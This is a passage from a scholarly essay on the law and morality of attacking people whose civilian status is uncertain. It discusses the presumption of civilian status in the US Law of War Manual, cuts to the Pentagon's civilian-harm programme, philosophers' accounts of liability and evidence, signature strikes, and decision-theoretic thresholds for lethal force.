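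In his 2010 critique of the ICRC's guidance, Schmitt proposed reversing the default. As Radončić and Stanley-Ryan summarise the argument, civilians who create doubt by their own voluntary choices should not benefit from that doubt. An attacker who is unsure whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation could presume that it does and attack. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, made the similar but narrower point that soldiers could hardly be blamed for misreading the situation and shooting back at people who carry weapons in a conflict zone.

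Melzer replied that civilians often raise doubts merely by being in a certain place, such as the approach to a checkpoint. The Harvard clinic's interviewees described inattentive drivers, which supports his point. These drivers hadn't chosen to look like attackers, so Schmitt's reason for withdrawing their protection does not apply to them. Under a reversed default, soldiers could have treated every one of them as a bomber until something showed otherwise.

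Schmitt's argument is stronger for someone who picks up a rifle and walks towards the fighting. But that person may be carrying the rifle for protection against robbers, as Schmitt and Schauss later acknowledged in their example of an armed man near an insurgent camp. The attacker would also have to know that the person was acting voluntarily, which is usually at least as hard to see as the purpose of the digging.

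### The American reversal

For years the United States formally rejected the doubt rule. The first edition of the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015, stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The manual still prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", but it argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage defenders to hide among civilians.

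W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and Pentagon lawyer who had contributed to drafts of the manual, strongly influenced these objections. He called the protocol's presumption a refusal to recognise "the realities of combat" and argued that it shifted the whole burden onto the attacking force. The defender chooses where to fight and what to wear, so Parks thought he should bear some of that burden when the attacker can't tell civilians from combatants.

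Academics and members of Congress criticised the manual's position. At a congressional hearing in March 2022, Caroline Krass, the department's general counsel, promised to review it, and in July 2023 the department reversed it. Under the revised manual, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual calls this the "starting point" for a commander's judgement. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Krass described the presumption as a legal duty.

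*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published by the American Society of International Law, explains that the revised manual does not require certainty. A commander must honestly believe that the target is lawful, but there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What counts as reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. They may not attack a man merely because he is of military age, since inferring his status from age and sex alone would be speculation.

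The revision also covers doubt about conduct, the issue that divided the Tallinn experts. Soldiers may not attack someone they presume to be a civilian unless the available information indicates that he is taking a direct part in hostilities. The American manual is now closer to the ICRC's position on this point than to Schmitt's 2010 proposal.

Another new passage lists precautions for verifying a target. Commanders might check it against no-strike lists, gather more images, or issue a warning to see how people respond. They might also recheck approved targets at reasonable intervals, which might have spared the school in Minab.

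Nasu and Watts objected that the new presumption goes further than the protocol. Article 50 applies only in cases of doubt, but they read the manual as requiring soldiers to view everything around them as civilian and disprove it before attacking. They asked whether this would cause "undue hesitation", especially in a large, fast-moving war, and whether the department had tested the presumption in realistic training. They also expected critics to use the presumption to accuse American troops of unlawful killing whenever civilians died.

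Krass wrote in her announcement that the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly, as long as they assess the information they have in good faith. A soldier who sees a man aim a rocket launcher at his patrol has enough information to overcome the presumption of civilian status at once. The drafters also added a footnote explaining that the presumption does not require soldiers to apply courtroom rules of evidence on the battlefield. The presumption should slow a soldier down mainly when he has little information, which is when hesitation is most likely to save a civilian. Hesitation would still lead to deaths when the person was in fact about to attack.

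The fear of exploitation is reasonable, but the presumption adds less to the risk than Parks suggested. A fighter already gains by dressing as a farmer, because the law forbids attacks on farmers and his enemy may not want to kill them. Removing the presumption would reduce that advantage only by exposing real farmers to more attacks. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan would put more of the responsibility on the defender. A government that urges its citizens to join in cyberattacks or makes it easier for them to buy guns should not let them believe they will be safe, and it can't expect enemy troops to stop protecting themselves entirely.

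Some military lawyers thought the change was unnecessary. In another post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, crossed out the words about presuming in one of the manual's examples and was left with roughly the existing definition of a civilian. He suggested that soldiers follow the advice about good faith and available information and ignore the presumption. However, the Army and Marine Corps already had a field manual telling soldiers to consider people and objects civilian when their status was in doubt. The field manual described this as a practice stricter than the law required. Cox saw it as a habit left over from counterinsurgency and thought the services should drop it.

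The Pentagon's change of mind also matters outside the United States, because a military power that long opposed the presumption now describes it as a legal duty, which strengthens the case that it is customary law. Articles 50 and 52 bind only states that joined the protocol, and they apply only to international armed conflicts. In a civil war, or for a state outside the protocol, the presumption has to rest on custom. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan think that states generally accept a customary rule but disagree about its scope. Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled and note that the ICRC's study of customary law has no separate rule on doubt.

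### The same text with fewer people to apply it

The July 2023 edition of the manual still appears to be in force, with no sign of a later revision. In August 2026, the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) from the Department of War, the Defense Department's new secondary name, referred readers to that edition.

The organisation that was supposed to help commanders find out who was a civilian has changed. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to prevent and respond to civilian harm. The military placed specialists in regional commands to study civilian life around possible targets, and some acted as "red teams" that challenged proposed strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence handled training and research.

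The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives, despite slow hiring and weak oversight. Senior officials then proposed eliminating or shrinking much of the programme, and work stalled even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a formal decision. The programme's steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a shared database of civilian harm. The inspector general concluded that the department might no longer be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

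ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth asked commanders early in 2025 to choose among three levels of cuts to the programme, and that none supported eliminating it. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". By the time the war with Iran began in 2026, the programme had shrunk from nearly 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command had only one of its 16 specialists left. The Department of War (2026) reports that the Center of Excellence was down to nine people by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Wes Bryant, who was the centre's head of civilian harm assessments until the department pushed him out, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre had "little to no influence" on operations.

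Oversight weakened elsewhere too. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and for complaining of "stupid rules of engagement". Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded. In April 2026, however, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, and ProPublica reported in August that a partial revival might be near.

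These cuts can weaken the presumption even if the manual does not change. A commander has to judge on the information available at the time, and the precautions he must take depend partly on his resources. If nobody is left to study how people use a neighbourhood, he has less information and can take fewer precautions. A commander with one specialist could then comply with the manual while making a decision that would have been careless if he had sixteen.

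The resulting death toll is harder to determine. The Department of War counted 153 civilians killed by American operations in Yemen in 2025, all in three air strikes that April. Its published entries do not show whether the attackers mistook civilians for fighters or hit them while aiming at something else. Senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

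### When there is time to ask

Once a person is captured, he no longer poses the same threat, and his captors can find out more about him. They now have to decide whether he is entitled to be a prisoner of war, rather than whether they may shoot him. That status matters to a captured fighter because a combatant who holds it may not be put on trial merely for having fought.

Under Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, captives who have committed a belligerent act and whose status is in doubt keep the convention's protection until a "competent tribunal" has determined their status. Under Article 45 of Additional Protocol I, a captive who took part in hostilities is also presumed to be a prisoner of war if he claims that status, appears to be entitled to it, or the side he fought for claims it for him. If doubt remains, he keeps the status until a tribunal decides. A captive who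 is not held as a prisoner of war and faces trial for an offence arising from the fighting can ask a court to decide his status before the trial.

The same man may thus be considered a civilian and, within an hour, be presumed a combatant. Both defaults give him the status that protects him better at the time. Civilian status protects him from direct attack, and prisoner-of-war status from prosecution for lawful acts of war.

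Nasu and Watts accept that formal presumptions, with burdens and standards of proof, may suit the controlled setting of detention. A tribunal can question the captive and compare his account with documents and other witnesses. If the soldiers in Paktika had detained Naiz Mohamed, they could have learned who he was through the same conversations that established it after his death, and sent him home.

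## Moral arguments about how much evidence is enough

Soldiers deciding whether to shoot often can't wait for more evidence, as a tribunal with a prisoner can, and the law does not specify exactly how sure they must be. Several philosophers have tried to work out an answer from the ordinary morality of killing.

One air strike is a useful test of their answers. Early on 21 September 2015, the coalition fighting the Islamic State destroyed two houses in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. In *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, published by Just Security, the American legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque examined the coalition's partly redacted report on the strike. The planners had intelligence, the latest of it from August, that the Islamic State was using a building next to the houses. Because there was only one access road, they thought the houses might belong to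 the same base. A drone recorded 95 minutes of footage over three days, which showed unarmed men opening and closing a front gate for cars, but no women or children. The planners called the men's behaviour "access control". They discounted the lack of weapons because Islamic State fighters tended to keep weapons out of sight at such places.

The Razzos had done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, so in philosophers' terms they were not liable to be killed. That doesn't settle whether the planners acted wrongly, since people can have good evidence for something false. In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War* (2011), Strawser uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong given all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the beliefs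 our evidence supports were true. Killing the Razzos was wrong in the fact-relative sense, but with strong enough evidence against them, it could have been permissible in the evidence-relative sense. The dispute is about how strong that evidence has to be.

### Moral liability is harder to see than legal status

Under the law, whether a person may be attacked depends on whether he belongs to a fighting force or is taking a direct part in hostilities. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks morality requires more. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011), he restates the theory of his book *Killing in War*, that a person is liable to attack if he is morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. How liable the person is depends on how much harm he contributes to, whether he does so intentionally, recklessly or negligently, what excuses he has, whether someone else is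 more responsible, and how far killing him would reduce the harm.

A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar, 2010) gives the example of a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing that he plans to attack his former boss. The gunsmith is slightly responsible for the attack because she chose to sell weapons and knew that buyers sometimes misuse them.

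McMahan argues that soldiers who are justly defending their country keep their right to life, although the law lets the invaders shoot them. A uniform can show which army a man belongs to, but not whether that army's cause is just or whether he would ever fire his rifle. Lazar lists what soldiers would have to know about each enemy before attacking: his personal history, the context in which he decided to fight, his connection to a particular threat, his capacity for responsible choice, and his beliefs and intentions. They would also have to know that their own cause was just, and they could not learn all this from what they see when aiming at someone.

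Lazar argues that this leaves McMahan with a dilemma. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many enemy soldiers are not liable, and since nobody can tell which ones, soldiers could never fight justly in practice. If it requires very little, voters and taxpayers on the unjust side are liable too. McMahan answers that one civilian's vote or taxes have a negligible effect on a war, and that killing him would not stop it. On the problem of knowledge, Strawser argues that if a stranger charges at you with a knife, you have enough evidence to defend yourself even though you don't know his life history. He thinks soldiers face the same uncertainty to a greater degree. This is convincing for a soldier under attack, but it helps much less with a man opening a gate, because the knife provided most of the evidence against the stranger.

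McMahan also thinks soldiers can rely on what they know about a group. If they reasonably believe that about 95% of the enemy's soldiers are liable, they may be permitted to kill one about whom they know nothing else. He imagines a helicopter crew facing 100 people in enemy uniform, including a civilian whom the others have forced to wear it. The crew shoot all 100, one by one, knowing that one of them is innocent. In McMahan's view, they don't violate the rule against intentionally killing the innocent, because they make a reasonable mistake about that person's identity. He therefore treats the civilian's death as a side effect, which has to be proportionate to what the crew achieve. By contrast, a terrorist who kills a child because he thinks all Israeli Jews are liable makes an unreasonable mistake about moral status.

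He adds that the same could be true with 99 disguised civilians and one soldier, if enough depended on stopping the soldier. That seems wrong, because the crew's excuse was that they reasonably believed each target was an enemy soldier, and nobody could reasonably believe that of a person who is 99% likely to be a civilian.

McMahan gives another reason for permitting attacks on soldiers who turn out to be harmless. These soldiers made themselves look dangerous by entering a war zone in uniform, and they draw fire away from more dangerous comrades. He compares them to a practical joker who pretends to be about to murder someone, who then shoots back. For this reason he revised his earlier view that people who attack someone by mistake can become liable to be killed in defence, however reasonable their mistake.

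The Razzos had not invited the mistake by wearing a uniform or playing a joke. They are more like the killer's harmless twin in an example of McMahan's that *Mortal Mistakes* (2022) discusses, in which a householder mistakes the twin for the killer. The philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that a householder who attacks the twin becomes liable to defensive force, while Strawser would exempt anyone who acted permissibly on the evidence. The planners in Mosul might not qualify for that exemption. McMahan's argument requires reliable knowledge that nearly everyone in a group is liable, and the coalition's report did not estimate how many men who open gates near a suspected enemy building are liable.

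### Haque's minimum

In *Law and Morality at War* (2017), Haque accepts that law and morality draw the line between targets and protected people in different places. He still thinks soldiers should usually follow the law, because they judge individual liability badly, especially when they are afraid or hate the enemy, and tend to underestimate their own fallibility. A soldier who attacks only combatants will therefore do wrong less often than one who tries to work out each person's moral responsibility. Parry and Viehoff, in *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, reply that a rule does not bind someone merely because it improves on his own judgement, since he should follow a still better rule if he has one. Even if Parry and Viehoff are right, soldiers will rarely have a rule that spares them from judging whether someone is a fighter.

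In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that soldiers need a minimum level of confidence that a person is a legitimate target before they attack. He starts from the premises that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and that killing civilians intentionally is worse than killing them unintentionally. He objects that letting the required certainty vary with the stakes, as Schmitt and Schauss later proposed, ignores both premises. It would permit soldiers to aim at people who are probably civilians, such as a man with a one in ten chance of being an enemy commander.

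Haque therefore argues that soldiers may not intentionally kill someone whom they believe to be a civilian, or whom they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever they hope to gain. Beyond this minimum requirement, how certain they must be depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Haque gives more weight to killing a civilian by mistake than to mistakenly holding back, which usually lets someone else die. If the target poses no immediate threat, he would almost always require conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

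The strike in Mosul fell well short of this standard. In Just Security, Haque describes the minimum as a reasonable belief "based on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". The film showed men opening a gate, which is as consistent with a family home as with a headquarters, so it did not help the planners tell which it was. They needed evidence that did not fit a family home. Haque concedes that the intelligence reports remain classified and might contain stronger evidence.

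Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts the idea of a floor but would define it by the evidence alone, so that a target must be more likely than not a combatant. One advantage is that a nervous soldier and a confident one with the same evidence would face the same rule. She also objects to giving killing extra weight above the floor, because the floor already accounts for the values at stake and Haque would count one of them twice. Even if he doesn't, she thinks the extra weight should be small, since soldiers owe special duties to their comrades and letting them die is serious. If she is right, a patrol protecting its own members could act on weaker evidence than Haque allows, though still not on the evidence from Mosul.

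### Lazar's alternative to a threshold

Seth Lazar, who posed the dilemma to McMahan, doubts that any fixed level of confidence can serve as the standard for killing. Like Haque, he is a deontologist, someone who thinks some acts can be wrong even when they lead to the best results. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers whether deontologists should require something like the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt before a killing, and finds "insurmountable obstacles" to such a requirement.

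*Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, a post on the Substack blog Fake Nous, points out that if no risk of killing an innocent person were acceptable, nobody could do anything. If the ban on such killing covered only acts certain to cause it, the ban would never apply, because nobody is ever certain. A threshold between these extremes gives odd results when soldiers make a series of decisions. If they may attack whenever they are 95% sure that the target is not a civilian, each of 20 strikes can meet the standard, but the chance that at least one kills a civilian is about 64% if the errors are independent. An officer who approved the strikes one at a time would be within the rule, but might break it by approving them together as a single operation.

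Lazar prefers decision theory, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability, as Schmitt and Schauss's formula does. In *Duty and Doubt*, he argues that deontologists can adopt its central ideas, despite its superficial resemblance to the view that only results matter. For example, they could count killing an innocent person as far worse than failing to save one. With weights like these, officers could hardly value one enemy commander's death at ten times a civilian's life. Haque's floor would still matter if the stakes were high enough, because a large enough gain would outweigh any finite penalty for killing a probable civilian.

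Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, adds that taking a bigger risk makes a wrongful killing worse. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there. In the other, she had heard a voice, which might have been a television, and thought the chance was 80%. Lazar thinks the killing itself is worse in the second version, while many philosophers would say that it is equally bad and only Allie's blame is greater. By going ahead at 80%, Allie shows that she values not killing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the job. At 1%, the figure could be as high as 100 times. She also makes Bruce less secure at 80%, because his life depends much more on luck.

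Lazar applies the same reasoning to war in *Sparing Civilians* (2015), where he defends the traditional view that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Some civilians may be liable to be killed and some soldiers may be innocent, but anyone who attacks a civilian takes a much greater risk of killing an innocent person than someone who attacks a soldier.

The attack in Mosul could achieve its purpose only if the Islamic State was using the houses. At even odds, the planners would have had to value destroying two enemy buildings at least as highly as sparing the families in two civilian ones. According to Haque, the planners did not state in their report what military value the houses were supposed to have, and the coalition had left them alone for weeks without any obvious harm. So the strike also seems wrong under Lazar's method.

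He and Haque disagree about planners who are wrongly confident. *Risky Killing* judges agents by their own probability estimates, provided that these are sincere and sane. Planners who had talked themselves into 95% confidence would then have committed a less serious wrong than colleagues who watched the same film, had doubts and fired anyway. This is a weakness of the view, because overconfidence is common. Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal into more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Haque deals with overconfident planners more directly, by requiring that a belief be reasonable.

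### Statistics about a group and evidence about a person

The planners also relied on an expectation that groups of adult men would be at an enemy base. Philosophers of law have long asked whether facts about a group can justify a judgement about one of its members. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Thomson describes an imaginary case in which Mrs Smith breaks her legs after swerving to avoid a taxi at night. She cannot see its colour, but the town has only two taxi companies, and Red Cab runs more taxis than Green Cab. A Red Cab taxi therefore more likely than not caused the crash, yet it seems wrong to make Red Cab pay.

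People may treat two kinds of evidence differently even when they look equally strong. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives the example of a bus that has caused harm. If a witness who is about 70% reliable identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus, a court will readily accept that evidence. But if there is no witness and the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the buses in town, most people would not find against the company.

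Thomson's explanation is that good evidence is causally connected to the fact in question. A witness reports a red taxi because the taxi was red, but Red Cab's market share has nothing to do with which driver was weaving across the road. Without such a connection, a correct verdict would be a matter of luck, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put her point. Schmalbeck, in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, found her main argument unconvincing. Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, notes that one could treat witnesses statistically too, by working out how often people like them are mistaken. So the difference can't simply be that one kind of evidence comes with a percentage.

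Enoch and colleagues think the difference is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 70% of the buses. Michael Pardo, a law professor, has argued that courts should instead care about safety, which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019).

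Sensitivity is a good test for the evidence in this report's main cases, but it doesn't neatly separate statistics from observation. The film of the Razzos' gate was evidence about particular people, yet the planners would have seen much the same thing if the houses had been ordinary homes. The same was true of Naiz Mohamed's digging. In both cases soldiers had watched an individual but still had little more than a generalisation about people who behave that way.

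It is less obvious why sensitivity should matter morally. If two strikes are equally likely to kill a civilian, the victims are no better off because one attacker had a more sensitive belief. Enoch and his co-authors share this worry, and in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* they warn against "knowledge-fetishism", or caring about knowledge for its own sake. Their 2012 article gives a practical reason to care about sensitivity, based on incentives. If courts convict people on the basis of group statistics, a person who obeys the law does nothing to reduce his chance of conviction, and so has less reason to obey it. Similarly, a young man whom an army will attack because of his age and his village gains no safety by refusing to join the insurgents.

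### Signature strikes and men of military age

In a signature strike, an attacker fires on a person whose identity is unknown because the person's behaviour matches a pattern associated with fighters. The United States used such strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. Soldiers in conventional wars rarely know their victims' names, so the common objection that attackers in signature strikes don't know them applies to conventional wars too. As Lazar observes, pilots and gunners aim at coordinates, and no set of rules could make war less anonymous.

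The best defence of signature strikes is that a good signature is evidence about individuals. Suppose a drone crew watches five men collect rockets from a known store at night, drive to a place from which insurgents have fired before, and set up a launcher. Almost no farmer would do all of that, so the crew's belief that the men are insurgents would be sensitive, meaning that the crew would probably not hold it if it were false. The men have also chosen to do the things that make them look dangerous. The crew doesn't need to know their names, and people could be killed by the rockets while it waited to learn them.

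That defence covers only patterns of behaviour that civilians rarely show. Driving in a convoy, carrying a rifle where most men own one, or visiting a house that fighters have used would not qualify. Signature strikes also tend to hit people who pose no immediate threat. Haque requires conclusive reason in such cases, and attackers who have not identified someone will often have trouble meeting that standard. They also cannot easily check whether a signature picks out fighters correctly, because they may never find out whom they killed.

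Assuming that men of military age are fighters makes checking even harder. In 2012 The New York Times reported, citing several administration officials, that the US government in effect counted all such men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government counted all of them as combatants. Counting the dead this way does not by itself authorise an attack, but it hides mistakes. If every man killed in a strike is recorded as a fighter, almost any signature that selects men will appear accurate.

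Officials defended the assumption to the Times by saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, are probably "up to no good". This is partly right. Nearly all fighters in most armed groups are young men, so a crew looking for a mortar team can sensibly pay less attention to the elderly and to small children. And if an army has given everyone a real chance to leave a town, the men who remain are more likely to be fighters than the men who lived there before. But this doesn't show that most young men are fighters. Those who stay may be guarding their homes or caring for their parents, or the army may have let only women and children through its checkpoints.

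Age and sex can help soldiers decide where to look, but they add very little to the case for killing a particular man. They are also insensitive to whether he is a fighter, since his age and sex would be the same if he had never fought.

### Signals that people can be held to

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger (who now publishes as Renée Jorgensen) tries to explain why only some mistakes are reasonable in the sense that they do not violate the apparent attacker's rights. If a robber points a realistic toy gun at a shopkeeper, who shoots him, the shopkeeper's mistake seems to wrong nobody, and the robber has little to complain about. Steffen Wong had much stronger grounds for complaint. His neighbour Anthony Simon, an American, shot him during a bad-tempered dispute, believing that Wong was a martial artist because he was Asian.

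In her explanation, defenders might die if they wait for proof and innocent people might die if they don't, so the risk should be shared fairly between them. She thinks social conventions determine what is fair by settling which actions signal a threat. Someone who pulls a gun on a stranger has given a signal that everybody understands, and can't complain if the stranger responds to it. Such conventions have moral limits. A fair signal presumably has to be one that people know about and can avoid giving without an unreasonable burden, which would rule out Wong's ancestry and the age of a young man in Mosul.

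War already has some conventions like this. Armies wear uniforms so that others can tell who they are, and a soldier who puts one on knows how the enemy will interpret it. The problem arises when one side makes up the signals as it goes along. American troops in Afghanistan treated digging beside a road as a sign of bomb-laying, but the farmers had no say in that, and some may never have heard of it. A farmer whose irrigation trench had silted up could avoid giving the signal only by letting his crops go dry.

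One objection is that people in a war zone never agreed to these conventions. Bolinger can reply that hardly anyone agrees to conventions in peacetime either, and that hers depend on fairness, not consent. In ordinary life, though, the same person may be a defender one day and a suspect the next, so a convention that protects defenders also benefits the people it endangers. An Afghan farmer bears the risk of a foreign patrol's mistakes without posing the same risk to the patrol. This seems to me a serious problem for applying the theory in occupied territory.

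It doesn't defeat every convention. Stopping at a well-marked checkpoint and not aiming a rifle at a patrol are both easy, and nearly everyone understands what they signal. Soldiers could hold people to conventions like these while recognising that a driver who doesn't stop because of failing brakes or a loud radio has signalled nothing. Any such rule would protect the Razzos, because what the planners counted against them was a gate, some visitors and a neighbouring building.

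### Who should bear the risk of waiting

Soldiers can often learn more about someone by moving closer or watching for longer, but both can be dangerous. In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a state should not normally ask its soldiers to accept that danger for the sake of civilians in territory it does not effectively control. They call a soldier "a citizen in uniform" and argue that the state owes him protection, as it does other citizens. They hold terrorists who choose to operate among civilians responsible for those civilians' deaths.

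The philosophers Margalit and Walzer attacked this position in The New York Review of Books in 2009. *Ghosts of Gaza*, a blog post about the exchange, quotes their complaint that the position "erodes the distinction between combatants and noncombatants". They imagined Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizing the Israeli kibbutz of Manara and mixing with the civilians there. Margalit and Walzer thought that Israeli soldiers should take the same care not to kill those civilians whether they were Israelis or foreigners. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this the "as-if" thesis, because it requires a commander to treat endangered civilians as if they were citizens of his own state.

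Kasher and Yadlin answered that whether soldiers must take risks for civilians depends on whether Israel effectively controls the territory. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army never effectively controls territory it still has to attack, and that in their example Hezbollah controlled Manara, the kibbutz. If soldiers must take risks for the Israelis there, control can't be the reason. Margalit and Walzer's claim was about the risk of killing foreigners, and in a later reply they denied that a state owes foreigners everything it owes its citizens, such as health care or schooling.

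A letter in The New York Review of Books also objected that, while professional soldiers accept danger as part of their job, most Israeli soldiers are conscripts who never volunteered for it. That is a good reason to limit the risks a state imposes on conscripts, but it does not show that those risks should pass to the civilians living where the conscripts fight, who didn't volunteer either. The conscripts at least have a weapon, armour and some choice about when to shoot.

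Walzer (2016) reads Kasher and Yadlin as saying that, in the conditions they describe in Gaza, morality cannot require Israeli soldiers to take any risk beyond what the military situation already produces. Walzer thinks it can require some, but neither side says how much would be too much. Haque proposes a more specific standard, under which soldiers accept as much risk as they need to reach the required level of certainty, and then take further precautions unless these would increase the danger to soldiers substantially more than they reduced the danger to civilians. Haque says that soldiers who can't or won't take the necessary risk must hold their fire.

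The Israeli debate was mostly about bystanders. Haaretz (2026) reports that Walzer, criticising Israel's bombing in the recent Gaza war, gave the example of a building with 40 apartments that was destroyed because a Hamas observation unit was on the roof. Unlike a bystander, a person whose status is unclear is the intended target, so soldiers have a stronger reason to check whether he is a fighter before they shoot. But holding fire may also endanger people other than the soldiers making the decision, such as villagers who use a mined road.

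The company commander in Paktika could have sent men down to look, at some risk of an ambush, or kept watching and warned traffic off the road. Margalit and Walzer would ask what he would have done if the man with the shovel might have been an American engineer. He would probably have tried to find out. This suggests that he had more time than the two minutes he took between the warning shots and the order to kill, though it doesn't prove that he owed Mohamed exactly the same effort.

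In Mosul, even Kasher and Yadlin's principle would give no reason to hurry. Haque found nothing in the coalition's report to suggest that its forces were in danger, that fighters were about to escape, or that commanders needed the drone elsewhere. The planners could have kept filming without putting any soldier at risk.

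## Calculating error rates and thresholds

If we can say how much worse it is to kill a farmer than to let a bomber go, we can use a short calculation to work out, at least roughly, how sure soldiers must be before they shoot.

### A threshold from the costs of error

Suppose soldiers are watching someone who is a fighter with probability p. If they attack, the chance that they are attacking a protected person is 1 − p, and that mistake costs C. If they hold fire, the chance that they are sparing a fighter is p, and that mistake costs F. Attacking has the lower expected cost when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

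p > C / (C + F)

If mistakenly attacking someone is nine times as bad as mistakenly holding fire, soldiers should attack only when they are more than 90% sure that the person is a legitimate target. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Courts and doctors face the same problem. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the formula for trials, where the law professor John Kaplan applied it in the late 1960s. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the version for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who has no firm diagnosis.

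Schmitt and Schauss's proposed attack rule also reduces to this formula if the weapon is as likely to kill a civilian as a fighter. In the earlier example, officers valued killing an enemy commander ten times as much as sparing a civilian, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or 9%. Schmitt and Schauss add that the value of a strike depends on what the death would achieve. If losing the commander has only a one in five chance of disrupting his force, F falls from ten to two and the threshold rises to a third.

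C is how much worse it is to attack a civilian than to spare him, and F is how much worse it is to spare a fighter than to attack him. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, illustrates why it matters that these are differences between outcomes, using one scholar's values for a trial: −10 for convicting an innocent person, −1 for acquitting a guilty one, 0 for a correct acquittal and +1 for a correct conviction. Comparing only the errors gives a conviction threshold of 10/11, or 91%. But convicting a guilty person is two points better than acquitting him, so the threshold should be 10/12, or 83%. In war, F should likewise include whatever the attackers gain by killing a fighter, minus the harm of killing him.

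No calculation can supply C and F. Scurich (2022), writing about aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between errors an inherently subjective value judgement. These judgements can differ widely. In a survey Jellema describes about restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures to use a necessary one, which implies a threshold above 99%. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints, which implies a threshold of 12.5%. Soldiers and farmers in Paktika might disagree just as much about C and F.

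Jellema suggests deciding how bad each kind of error would be, checking the threshold this implies, and revising either the weights or the threshold, whichever seems less reasonable. An officer who learns that the value he placed on a commander commits him to firing at a threshold of 9% might decide that the value was wrong.

The formula also requires p and the harms to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same risk twice. An officer would do this if he lowered p because a man might be only a cook, then lowered F because sparing a cook does little harm.

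People who hold that rights cannot be traded have a more basic objection, also raised by Haque, that under this calculation a large enough gain can justify killing someone who is probably innocent. Making C infinite would not help, because the threshold would then be 100%. Lazar favours a decision-theoretic approach, but Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects weighting outcomes by their probability. He argues that this makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of some value as possible, whereas a rule against killing governs how people act. In his view, risk changes what kind of act a person performs. A soldier who fires at a man who may be a farmer is gambling with the man's life, rather than committing a fraction of a murder, and the question is whether soldiers may take that gamble.

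Tenenbaum accepts that the size of the risk matters. A driver taking food to famine victims may cross farmland where children are very unlikely to be playing, but not farmland where they often play. So his approach still needs some estimate of p, although he thinks it usually doesn't have to be a number.

### From a cue to a probability

Consider a town with 1,000 adults, 50 of them fighters. Observers look for a cue, such as repeated night trips to a road that insurgents mine. The cue appears in 80% of the fighters and 4% of the civilians, so it flags 40 fighters and 38 civilians, and p for a flagged person is about 51%. Soldiers who attacked everyone flagged would attack 38 civilians and miss 10 fighters. If C is nine times F, those errors would total 352 times F, while the errors from attacking nobody would total 50 times F.

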